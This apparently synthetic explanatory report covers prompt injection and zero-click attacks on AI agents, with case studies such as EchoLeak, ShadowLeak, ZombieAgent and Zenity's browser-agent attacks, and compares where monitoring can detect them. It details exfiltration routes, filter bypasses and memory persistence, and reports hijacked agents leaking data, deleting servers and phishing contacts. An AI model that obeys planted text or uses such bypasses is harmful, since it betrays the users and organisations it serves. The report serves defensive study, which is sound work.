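# Prompt injection and zero-click attacks on AI agents: detection inside the agent loop and its limits

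## How an agent works and why it can be misled by what it reads

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools repeatedly. It might search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command, and it uses each result to choose its next step. Strangers wrote much of the text these tools return. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting text in an email, a page or a file. The agent reads the text during ordinary work and then does something its user never asked for, such as sending private documents to an outside address. In a zero-click attack, the victim makes no mistake and may see nothing odd.

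The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June 2026 conference talk by Ariel Fogel, who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and works for the security vendor Pillar Security. Fogel called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem and said it has become more dangerous because a successful attack, which once produced only a bad answer, can now set off a chain of real actions. Since no one can guarantee that an agent will ignore planted text, much defensive work tries to detect attacks in progress. One place to detect them is the agent loop, the cycle in which the model reads, acts and receives a result.

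### The agent loop

A user might ask an agent to summarize today's unread email. The model has no direct access to the mailbox. It receives the request and a list of available tools, and it outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to search the inbox for unread messages. Ordinary software executes the call, adds the messages to the model's input, and runs the model again. The input now contains the user's request, the earlier tool call and the emails. The model can call another tool, perhaps to open an attachment, or write the summary. When its output contains no tool call, the loop stops and the user gets the answer.

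The notation of He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, makes this easier to reason about. Call the user's task T. At step t the model chooses an action A_t, which may include some written reasoning as well as one or more tool calls, and executing those calls produces the tool output O_t. The context H_t is everything that came before step t:

- H_1 = (T)
- H_2 = (T, A_1, O_1)
- H_3 = (T, A_1, O_1, A_2, O_2)

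and so on. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on the context, written A_t ~ π(· | H_t), where π is the model's policy. (Real products also put the developer's standing instructions, the system prompt, at the top of every context. The notation leaves them out.)

Suppose that one of the five emails comes from an attacker and contains a request aimed at the agent. O_1 becomes O_1′, so H_2 becomes H_2′, and the model draws its next action from π(· | H_2′). The attacker has not changed π, the model's weights, the system prompt or the user's request. If the attack works, A_2′ is a call that sends a document to a stranger, and A_3′ can still be the summary the user wanted.

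The attacker has only this one channel, but can use it at any step where the agent reads something the attacker can write to. The planted text then stays in the context. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes the same loop formally, and in its description every later tool call and the final answer are also functions of the poisoned output.

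According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), planted text can change which tool the model selects, what values the model passes to it, or how the model interprets the results of earlier calls. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not from attacks that need no extra tool. A defender can block the first kind, such as a payment in the middle of an email summary, by withholding the tool. Restricting the toolset does not stop the second kind. For example, if the user asked the agent to summarise a document and publish the summary, an attacker can get text of their choice published through the same call the user authorised.

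### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

A model can act on a request in an email, even when the user only asked for a summary, partly because of the form of its input. Software converts the whole context into tokens, fragments of text that each have an integer code, and passes them to the model as a single sequence. The developer Simon Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", wrote in a 2023 post, now part of a series (Willison (2025), *Prompt injection*), that any difference between instructions and other text "is flattened down to that sequence of integers". The model then computes a likely continuation. It has learned to follow instructions, but nothing in the format forces it to follow T and merely read O_1.

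Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to a database. A carelessly written website builds these commands by pasting a visitor's input into a template, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can make the database run it. The two attacks look alike because in both, something that should have been data ends up as an instruction.

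In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets that input as a command. This works because databases already handle commands and stored values differently. In a language model, the article says, "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour the user's instructions, or marking which parts of the text are data, adds a distinction that the technology does not inherently have. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same point about skills, which are packages of instructions that users install to extend an agent. Ordinary injection attacks exploit a parser that fails to separate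 code from data, but for skills no such separation has been defined. A skill's short description even enters the system prompt as soon as the user installs it, whether or not the agent ever uses the skill.

The article warns that engineers who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, install anything described as one, and consider the problem solved. It instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that they lack themselves. Engineers can usually repair a confused deputy, but the article calls language models "inherently confusable". This leaves designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and to give up the application if the remaining risk is too high.

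Developers use role tags to label each stretch of text in a model's context as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. The tags are meant to let current models use information from tool output without following instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models' internal representations of text reflect these tags. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to identify which tag a piece of text was under. The training data placed the same texts under every tag, so the probes could not rely on wording. The researchers then put user messages from 200 real conversations under a tool tag. Despite the tool tag, the probes in the four models tested gave the messages an average probability of 76–88% of being user text and at most 20% of being tool output.

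These models seem to infer who is speaking mostly from how the text sounds, which an attacker controls. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is not known whether larger ones represent roles in the same way.

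Models can still resist malicious instructions in what they read. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain fake user command in a web page, most of the models they tested complied in 0–2% of cases. Only the small gpt-oss-20b complied more often (26%). They attribute this resistance to training that taught models to recognise familiar attacks, which is a different skill from recognising where a text came from. If they are right, the resistance should weaken as attacks look less like those in the training data.

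Developers can't simply train models never to act on anything in a tool output, because people want agents that can act on what they read. A user may say "complete the to-do list in this file", which means the file should supply the instructions. He and colleagues exclude such cases from what their defence tries to stop. They argue that a user who gives full control to a file that strangers can edit has authorised whatever it contains. Many tasks fall between that request and a plain summary, with outside text legitimately deciding part of what the agent does. For example, a user may want an email to go to one colleague if a web page is in English and to another if it is not. Whether a sentence is a proper instruction or an attack can therefore depend on the task, and can't be determined from the sentence alone.

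### Kinds of attack

A direct prompt injection is part of the input that someone gives the model directly, such as a chat message written to override the developer's instructions. An indirect prompt injection is part of outside content that the application adds to the model's context, such as a web page, email, document or tool response.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Until then, they wrote, people had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that an attacker could instead leave text where a model was likely to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. Hidden text on a web page could steer Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, when the user had the assistant open beside the page. Bing Chat's filters missed instructions on a page that they normally caught in the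 chat window. The researchers also built a mock email assistant, and a planted message made it forward the attack to the user's contacts. In another test, the assistant saved part of the attack in its long-term memory, and reading that memory in a later session compromised it again.

These were qualitative demonstrations on 2023 models, and the mock assistant's tools returned prepared content. A similar attack on a code-completion product lost much of its effect inside larger programs. Still, the paper established who the victim is. In an indirect injection the user is innocent and the attacker may never have access to the agent at all. (There is an awkward case in between, which Greshake and colleagues also describe: a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat, so that the injection arrives by the direct route from someone who means no harm.)

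Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although many people use the terms interchangeably. It means getting a model to break the safety rules its developer trained into it, for instance to explain how to make a weapon, and it is typically the user who tries this. By Willison's test, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted and untrusted text. The two can overlap, since an attacker may use an injection to jailbreak a model or a jailbreaking technique to get an injection past a filter.

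The distinction matters when choosing a detector, meaning any component that judges whether a text, an internal state or an action shows an attack. A request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address contains nothing forbidden, and users make such requests every day. It is an attack only if a stranger wrote it, and Willison points out that a detector trained on jailbreaks may well miss it.

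The terms one-click and zero-click describe what the victim has to do. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the difference using a real flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract a company's data with a single email. In a one-click attack, the agent's answer contains a link that carries the private data, which reaches the attacker only if the victim clicks the link. In a zero-click attack, the data leaves without any action by the victim beyond ordinary use of the agent, such as typing a question. The victim doesn't have to click on anything suspicious, which is the mistake that security training teaches people to avoid.

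### Measuring attacks and defences

Four measures recur in the research:

- The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that a detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.
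- The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Even a small false-positive rate can be a problem for agents because a single task can involve many tool calls. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks that take twenty calls (1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18). The AUROC does not show this problem because it averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would be unacceptable in any product. The detection rate also does not determine the attack success rate, because the model can ignore an attack that the detector misses.

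Many of the published numbers come from one benchmark, AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office, a bank, a chat service and a travel agency, fills them with invented data, and gives the agent 74 tools for reading and changing that data. Its 97 user tasks are divided among the office (40), the chat service (21), the travel agency (20) and the bank (16). A typical task is to pay a bill that the agent finds in a file. Each environment also has between five and nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. The benchmark has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings. It is still in regular use, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*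 (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four environments.

AgentDojo places the planted text where a stranger's text would appear, such as the body of an email, and then runs the agent. Fixed code checks the simulated environment for the attack's effects, such as a money transfer or a sent email. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. Besides the attack success rate, they report benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack present, and utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects. A defence that blocked every tool call would reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it would also lower both utility scores.

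A low attack success rate can also be misleading. In the original 2024 AgentDojo tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models scored better because they often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when an injection took hold. The benchmark can also run each attacker goal as an ordinary user request, to show whether the model is able to complete it. Debenedetti and colleagues also warn that it is extremely easy to build a fragile defence against any specific attack, so they made AgentDojo a framework to which other researchers can add new attacks, including ones designed against a particular defence.

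## How a zero-click attack proceeds, and what has been seen in practice

To steal documents through someone else's AI agent, an attacker must get text into a place the agent reads, such as an inbox (delivery). The agent must then load that text into its context while working on something else (retrieval), and the model must act on it (hijacking). The agent also needs private data in its context or within reach of its tools, and there must be a route out for that data (exfiltration). Some attackers instead want the agent to do something else harmful, such as make a purchase or send a message in the victim's name. An attack may also leave text where the agent will read it again in a later session (persistence).

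A theft needs all of these stages except persistence, so a defender who could reliably block any of the required stages would stop it. Real products tend to have partial safeguards at several stages, and an attacker has to find the gap in each.

### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages of an intrusion, which defenders use to look for places to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) propose one for prompt injection in *The Promptware Kill Chain*. They argue that planted prompts now behave like malware, and call them promptware. Their seven stages overlap only partly with the ones above.

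| Promptware stage | What happens | Where it falls in the simpler account |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | Delivery and retrieval |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model past its safety training or the developer's restrictions | Part of hijacking |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text has the model find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach | Part of access to private data |
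| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | Persistence |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | No counterpart |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, applications or users | No counterpart |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code | Exfiltration or another harmful act |

A simple theft needs neither command and control nor lateral movement, and it may not need privilege escalation. Brodt and colleagues equate privilege escalation with jailbreaking and note that an attacker can skip it when the planted text contains only instructions the model would follow for its user anyway. Instructions to open a web page or forward a file are usually of this kind.

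They distinguish two forms of persistence. A poisoned document in a shared folder becomes active again only when a query retrieves it. Text that gets into an agent's long-term memory is worse, because the application loads the memory into every later session, whatever the user asks. Memory can also obscure where text came from. Researchers at the University of Washington found that some browser agents mixed information from different sites, probably because they were revising and compressing what they had stored. An agent that ignores an instruction on a web page might therefore follow it later, when it appears in the agent's own notes.

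Brodt and colleagues counted how many stages of an attack were covered in each of 36 studies and incidents dated from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 covered more than three stages. Seven of the 12 from 2024 covered four or more, as did 15 of the 21 since then. None covered more than five. ZombieAgent, a January 2026 attack on ChatGPT that combined poisoned memory with self-copying messages, was among the attacks that covered five.

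The paper interprets these figures as showing that attacks evolved from simple tricks to multistep campaigns, but the sample is too limited to show that. The cases were selected for their prominence, only three date from 2023, and many are demonstrations by researchers, who have a reason to make each one more elaborate than the last. The figures are better evidence of which attacks are possible against real products than of what criminals do.

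### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's email, files and chat history and adding what it finds to a language model's context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found that an attacker could exploit this design to steal data with a single email, in a zero-click attack. The attacker needed no account at the target organisation. Aim disclosed the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), and Reddy and Gujral later matched each step to the safeguard it defeated.

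**Delivery.** Microsoft had a classifier meant to stop injections before they reached the model. Aim's email got through because it read like instructions to the employee who received it and never mentioned an AI. Ravia says such emails are inherently difficult to recognise as attacks and that good training data on real injections is scarce.

**Retrieval.** Copilot then had to retrieve the email when an employee asked about something else. Ravia assumed that Copilot, like many RAG systems, looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so a short email about one subject would rarely match. Aim's email was long and touched on many routine workplace subjects, so Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics. The boundary between outsiders' mail and the company's own material failed here because Copilot searched both and put the results in the same context.

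**Hijacking and access to private data.** The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the rest of its context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot was the confused deputy, since it could see company files that the sender could not. Ravia wanted a narrower term than "prompt injection" because naming a specific problem can suggest a specific defence, as when programmers distinguished stack overflows from other buffer overflows and then built a protection against them. In EchoLeak, an outside email referred to data beyond itself, and a defender could look for such references even when the wording seems harmless.

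**Exfiltration.** Copilot could not send email, so the data had to leave through its answer. The model wrote a web address with the stolen information inside it, and any request to that address would deliver the information to whoever ran the server. Three safeguards stood in the way:

- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the usual notation for a link and missed another valid one. At this point the attack still needed a click.
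- Aim switched from a link to an image, which the browser loads by itself when it displays an answer. The same gap in the filter let the image address through, and the attack no longer needed a click.
- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, and the attacker's server was not on it. A Microsoft Teams service was on the list, however, and would fetch outside addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

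Aim had already found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. The Teams route removed that last requirement.

Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email got it to leave out the citation. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far, the documents and messages Copilot had retrieved, and details such as the user's name and organisation. The context held only part of what Copilot could read, so how much an attacker got from one answer would have depended on what the employee had been asking about.

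Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had begun partial repairs by April 2025 and deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. It published an advisory on June 11, the same day Aim made the attack public. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked kinds of link and image from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of external messages. Those options restore the boundary that failed at retrieval, but Copilot may then overlook relevant mail. Ravia maintains that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack before the fix.

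*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" zero-click prompt injection exploit, meaning that it worked on a widely used product. Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used it against a customer. Brodt and colleagues list an earlier demonstration on the same product, from August 2024, in which researchers used a malicious email to take login codes from Copilot. Ravia's grounds for calling EchoLeak the first are that it needed no specific behaviour from the user and put no tight limit on which data the attacker could take.

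Brodt and colleagues count four of their seven stages in EchoLeak, but two of the four fit only if the stages are interpreted broadly. They count it as privilege escalation that Copilot automatically mixed the email with internal data, although nobody had to jailbreak the model. They also treat the email's presence in the mailbox as persistence, which would apply to almost any injection sent by email. A high stage count is therefore easier to reach than you would expect from the word "campaign".

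### Demonstrations on other products

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has shown that zero-click attacks also work on products other than Copilot. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Zenity Labs (2025) presented AgentFlayer, a set of zero-click attacks on ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Einstein, the coding tool Cursor and other products. According to JikGuard's *AI agents face prompt injection and persistence risks, researchers warn* (2025), an emailed injection got ChatGPT to open a linked Google Drive, agents built with Copilot Studio leaked customer records, and Einstein rerouted customers' emails. According to Brodt and colleagues, text planted in a support ticket led Cursor to give away credentials. AllMind AI's *Zenity Labs Exposes Widespread "AgentFlayer" Vulnerabilities Allowing Silent Hijacking* reports that some vendors issued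 patches and others described the behaviour as intended.

Zenity then turned to browsers with built-in agents. Since the mid-1990s, browsers have enforced the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading or acting on another site where the user is logged in. A browser agent acts with the user's access across all their tabs and accounts, so text on one site can lead it to act on any other. The same-origin policy does not prevent this.

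#### Comet

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack on Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity. The researchers sent an ordinary-looking calendar invitation, and a user asked Comet to accept it. Text in the invitation directed the agent to a website the researchers controlled. The agent then looked through folders on the user's computer, opened a file of dummy credentials, and sent the contents out inside a web address. Comet displayed a warning after the data had gone in one version of the attack, and no warning in another version that ran in the background.

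Comet could open local files by design, and the attack exploited no conventional software bug. The agent treated reading the files as a step towards accepting the meeting. Zenity calls this "intent collision", meaning the agent merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan.

Zenity reported the attack in October 2025. Perplexity reproduced it, rated it critical, and added a rule in the browser's code that denies the agent access to local files. Zenity confirmed in February 2026 that the original attack no longer worked. However, Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* also reports that Zenity got around the block twice after Perplexity shipped it, by reaching the same files through addresses the rule did not cover. A rule in code does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is, but it still has to cover every route to what it protects.

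#### Claude in Chrome

In August 2026, again at Black Hat, Zenity presented attacks on five browser agents. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack on Anthropic's Chrome extension. A user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. Claude ran the attacker's code inside the user's logged-in browser and still produced the summary.

The researchers used this to copy the user's Gmail inbox and to share every file in the user's Google Drive with an account they controlled, which would have kept its access even if the user changed their password. They also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts, since all three send sign-in or reset codes by email and the attacker's code could read the inbox.

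Zenity found that the basic attack also worked in the mode where Claude asks before acting, because the tool that runs code did not need the usual approval. In that mode, however, the Google Drive attack required the victim to approve a plan that listed Drive among the sites Claude would use. The plan looked reasonable, but the victim still had to act, so "zero-click" fits that variant poorly.

Anthropic closed Zenity's first report as "Informative" in January 2026 and told Zenity that a second report, which described the account takeovers, was not eligible for its disclosure programme. The reported flaws were still unpatched in August, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*.

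Anthropic has nonetheless changed the product since Zenity's reports. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes newer models trained on more attacks, better screening of web content, and a check on each action before it runs. In the company's own tests, attacks from professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system) succeeded 16.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025. With the newer safeguards, they succeeded 0.3% of the time against Fable 5 and never against Opus 5. Anthropic does not say whether these tests included Zenity's attacks, and when Zenity published those attacks, it wrote that the vulnerabilities persisted. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without running the original attacks against the current product.

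#### ChatGPT Atlas

Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes two attacks on OpenAI's browser, Atlas, which had more built-in restrictions than any other agentic browser Zenity had tested. In the first, the researchers planted a comment under a post on X, and a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned there. Atlas then sent phishing messages to all the user's WhatsApp contacts. In the second, which began the same way, Atlas filled an Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

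Most of the safeguards the researchers met relied on a model to judge whether a page looked malicious or whether the user really wanted an action, and the researchers bypassed all of these. They could not bypass a limit in Atlas's code that prevented the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, which it did. Rufus had received no injection, only an ordinary request that appeared to come from the customer.

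OpenAI received the report in January 2026 and replied in February, acknowledging "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". It issued no patch, which Zenity considers understandable because the agent's whole job is to read pages and act on them. OpenAI had already said in December 2025 that some prompt injection attacks on AI browsers are likely to persist (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

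#### Planted browser history

Zenity also found a way to make an attack last. With one click by the user or the agent, an attacker could add false entries to the browser's history, which agents later read as facts about the user. These entries led Google's Gemini in Chrome to delete live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and on Atlas they gave the attacker access to a private code repository. The entries stayed until someone cleared the history by hand.

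#### How much weight to give the demonstrations

Zenity stands to benefit from these results. It announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the 2026 presentation, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. The vendors' responses give the work some independent support, most clearly for Comet, whose maker, Perplexity, reproduced the attack. But other vendors again told Zenity that the behaviour was intended, so a vendor may not have issued a patch because it doesn't consider the behaviour a flaw.

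The demonstrations also provide little evidence of how often such an attack would succeed across users with different settings and requests. Zenity built the Comet invitation by repeatedly trying versions on accounts it had set up itself. Zenity Labs points out that a real attacker could do the same before sending the finished invitation to a target once, which makes a polished attack plausible.

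### Evidence of attacks in the wild

Confirmed losses are harder to find than demonstrations. Brodt and colleagues date the first real financial loss to November 2024, when someone got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 in cryptocurrency. That person messaged the agent directly, so this was not an indirect injection or a zero-click attack.

Researchers can more easily count planted text on public web pages. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The team first searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, but this mostly found articles and research papers about prompt injection. So they had Google's Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand.

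Much of what remained was not criminal. Some site owners had planted jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Others wanted AI assistants to recommend their business or to stay away. A few pages tried to steal data, and some tried to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer, but these attempts were crude and looked like experiments or pranks. Google did not find significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

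Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The comparison suggests growing interest if the mix of sites in the archive stayed about the same, but it can't show whether any agent read the pages or followed their instructions.

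The security company Forcepoint published its own examples in the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concluded that the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents. In an independent count, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches semi-manually. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or only roughly eight pages in a million. Fewer than half of their initial matches were injections.

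Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections themselves, often to fend off or identify AI crawlers. Another 17.6% came from people who supply content to a platform, such as employers posting job advertisements. Only 220 injections, 1.8% of the total, were in comments and similar user contributions. These most closely resemble the comment that hijacked Atlas, although a site's owner can also be an attacker.

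Both counts have the same gaps. Common Crawl omits most social media, where Zenity planted its comment, and it contains no private email or calendar invitations, which were used to attack Copilot, Claude and Comet. Both teams also began with phrases that researchers already associated with prompt injection. The EchoLeak email was written to look like a note to an employee, so it would probably not have matched. The searches were therefore more likely to find crude attacks, and their finding that most attacks are crude is weak evidence about targeted ones.

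Khodayari and colleagues also tested the collected injections in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarised web pages. Compliance was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure. Many of the injections were simple and repetitive (the most common template is a request for random numbers), and the trials measured only their effect on a summary, so these rates do not indicate how often a carefully built attack would succeed against an agent with access to someone's accounts.

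## What network monitoring sees and what only the agent loop shows

A company can watch for a hijacked agent from several places, and each gives a different record of the same attack. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a monitoring tool by telling a coding agent to download and build a small program. The program's README file sent the agent to a web page. Hidden text on that page got the agent to read a system file that lists the computer's user accounts and send it to an outside server, as though this were a step in the build.

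The company could have monitored the agent from its own network, the computer's operating system, or a proxy between the agent and its model. It could also have used hooks, which are points in the agent loop where outside code can observe or stop a step.

| Position | What a monitor there would record | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Company network | Connections to the model provider, the web page and the outside server, with times and sizes | The user's request, the hidden text and, if the traffic is encrypted, the stolen data |
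| Operating system | The programs that ran, the opening of the accounts file, and the connection that followed | The reason for any of it |
| Model proxy | The user's request, the text of the page, the command the model proposed, and the output | Anything the command did that its output didn't show |
| Hooks | The same request, command and output in labelled fields, with a chance to stop the command | What a program does once it has started |

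### The company network

Agents encrypt nearly all their traffic. A company can decrypt it by installing its own certificate on every machine and routing connections through an inspecting proxy. However, compliance teams in regulated industries often refuse to allow this, according to *Prompt and Tool Call Visibility* (Ben Naim, 2026), a post from ARMO, which sells operating-system-level monitoring. Without decryption, network monitoring shows that a laptop contacted a model provider, which it may do all day, but not what it sent or received.

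Network monitoring can miss leaked data even when the traffic is decrypted. Data-loss prevention tools compare outgoing traffic with patterns and fingerprints taken from confidential documents. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025) gives the example of an agent that turns a 500 KB document into a 2 KB summary. The summary contains the same secrets, but none of its text matches. Checking destinations can also fail, because the attacker may be able to use an approved one, as EchoLeak did with Microsoft Teams.

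Even after decryption, an outgoing message can be identical whether the user requested it or a planted instruction triggered it. To tell the two cases apart, a detector needs the user's request and some record of where the recipient's address came from, and the message contains neither.

Iqbal works for Zscaler, a network security company. The document's evidence is thin, consisting of 28 minutes of one company's proxy logs, with 525 sessions. Of these, 57 came from Cursor, a coding tool the company did not manage, which uploaded 56 KB of what was probably source code. The data-loss tools raised no alarm, which Iqbal reports as 0% detection. But nothing in the logs indicates an attack, so the figure is little help in estimating how often such tools would miss one.

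Network monitoring is good at finding agents, including ones a company didn't know it had. In the same logs, Iqbal could identify Cursor's sessions without decrypting anything, from the client names, the server addresses and bursts of requests too fast for a person.

### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the victim's browser sent the request that carried the data out, so the request crossed the victim's network. Radware, which is developing a product to protect agents, found an attack on ChatGPT, called ShadowLeak, in which the request did not cross the victim's network. Radware reported the attack to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

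The attacker sent an email containing instructions in text too small or too pale to notice. Later, an employee who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail asked it to summarise the day's messages or research a topic in the inbox. The agent read the planted email, collected names, addresses and other details from the rest of the mailbox, and requested a web address that contained them. The request went straight from OpenAI's servers, where the agent was running, to the attacker. The company's firewall and the employee's laptop therefore could not record it, and a list of approved sites on the company's network would not have blocked it.

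Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) reports that a simple version of the attack worked about half the time in repeated runs. The success rate "improved considerably" when the researchers made the request look like urgent compliance work, but Radware gives no figure for that version.

A second attack, ZombieAgent, got around the guardrails OpenAI had added after ShadowLeak. Zvika Babo of Radware reported it in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026). The data again left from OpenAI's servers. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) describes two additions. The attacker's rules could enter the agent's long-term memory, and the agent then followed them in later sessions, often before answering the user. The agent could also collect addresses from the mailbox and send the attack to them. Once the rules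 were in memory, the attacker did not need to send the victim anything more, so mail filters had nothing further to catch.

Radware advises companies to log every action their agents take. Customers using a hosted agent can do this only if the provider makes the records available. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) notes that some third-party services expose logs but no hooks, so the customer can check actions afterwards and raise an alert but can't prevent them. OpenAI's servers handled the employee's request, the text of the email and the outgoing web request, so OpenAI could have detected an attack that the customer couldn't see.

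### The operating system and the model proxy

When an agent runs on the company's own machines, the operating system can record every program it starts, every file it opens and every connection it makes, whichever framework the developers used. The record doesn't show why the agent did these things. Zheng and colleagues point out that an agent writing a data-analysis script looks the same at this level as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a related problem on developers' laptops. The agent runs under the developer's account, in programs the developer launched, so security software can't easily tell whether the developer or the agent issued a command.

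A proxy between the agent and its model has the opposite strengths. Agents usually send the whole context with every model call, so the proxy receives H_t, including the hidden text and the user's request, and then the proposed action A_t in the model's reply. But someone has to decrypt the traffic and, as Ben Naim notes, write a separate parser for each provider's format. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) adds that when several agents share one process, the proxy needs extra information to tell which of them acted.

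The proxy also relies on what the agent reports about its tools' actions. If a build script copies a file to an unauthorized recipient and then prints "done", the next request to the model includes only "done" as the script's output.

### Hooks before and after a tool call

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists more than thirty events at which Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can run a customer's own code. A few cover the basic cycle. One hook receives the request, T, when the user submits a prompt. Another receives the proposed action, given as the tool's name and arguments, before each tool call. This hook can refuse the call, and Claude Code then shows the model the reason.

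Hooks that run after a tool call can't undo what the tool did. They are still useful because the output may contain an attack that the model has not yet acted on. Claude Code has a hook that runs when a group of parallel calls has finished and before the next model call. In the session that Zheng and colleagues staged, a hook after the page was fetched could have caught the hidden text, and a hook before the next command could have stopped the theft. A detector at the second point could also have compared the command with the user's request to build a program. (Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to make such judgements before an action runs.)

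*Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists similar hooks in Cursor and in two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. The framework runs the check, so a harmful call is still checked even if planted text persuades the model to request it.

The security and search company Elastic used Cursor's hooks to log more than 13 million tool-call events from over 1,100 of its own machines in the first two months after a rollout in May. Cursor pauses before some actions until the hook returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic's script always returns "allow", because the company wanted a record without slowing its developers down.

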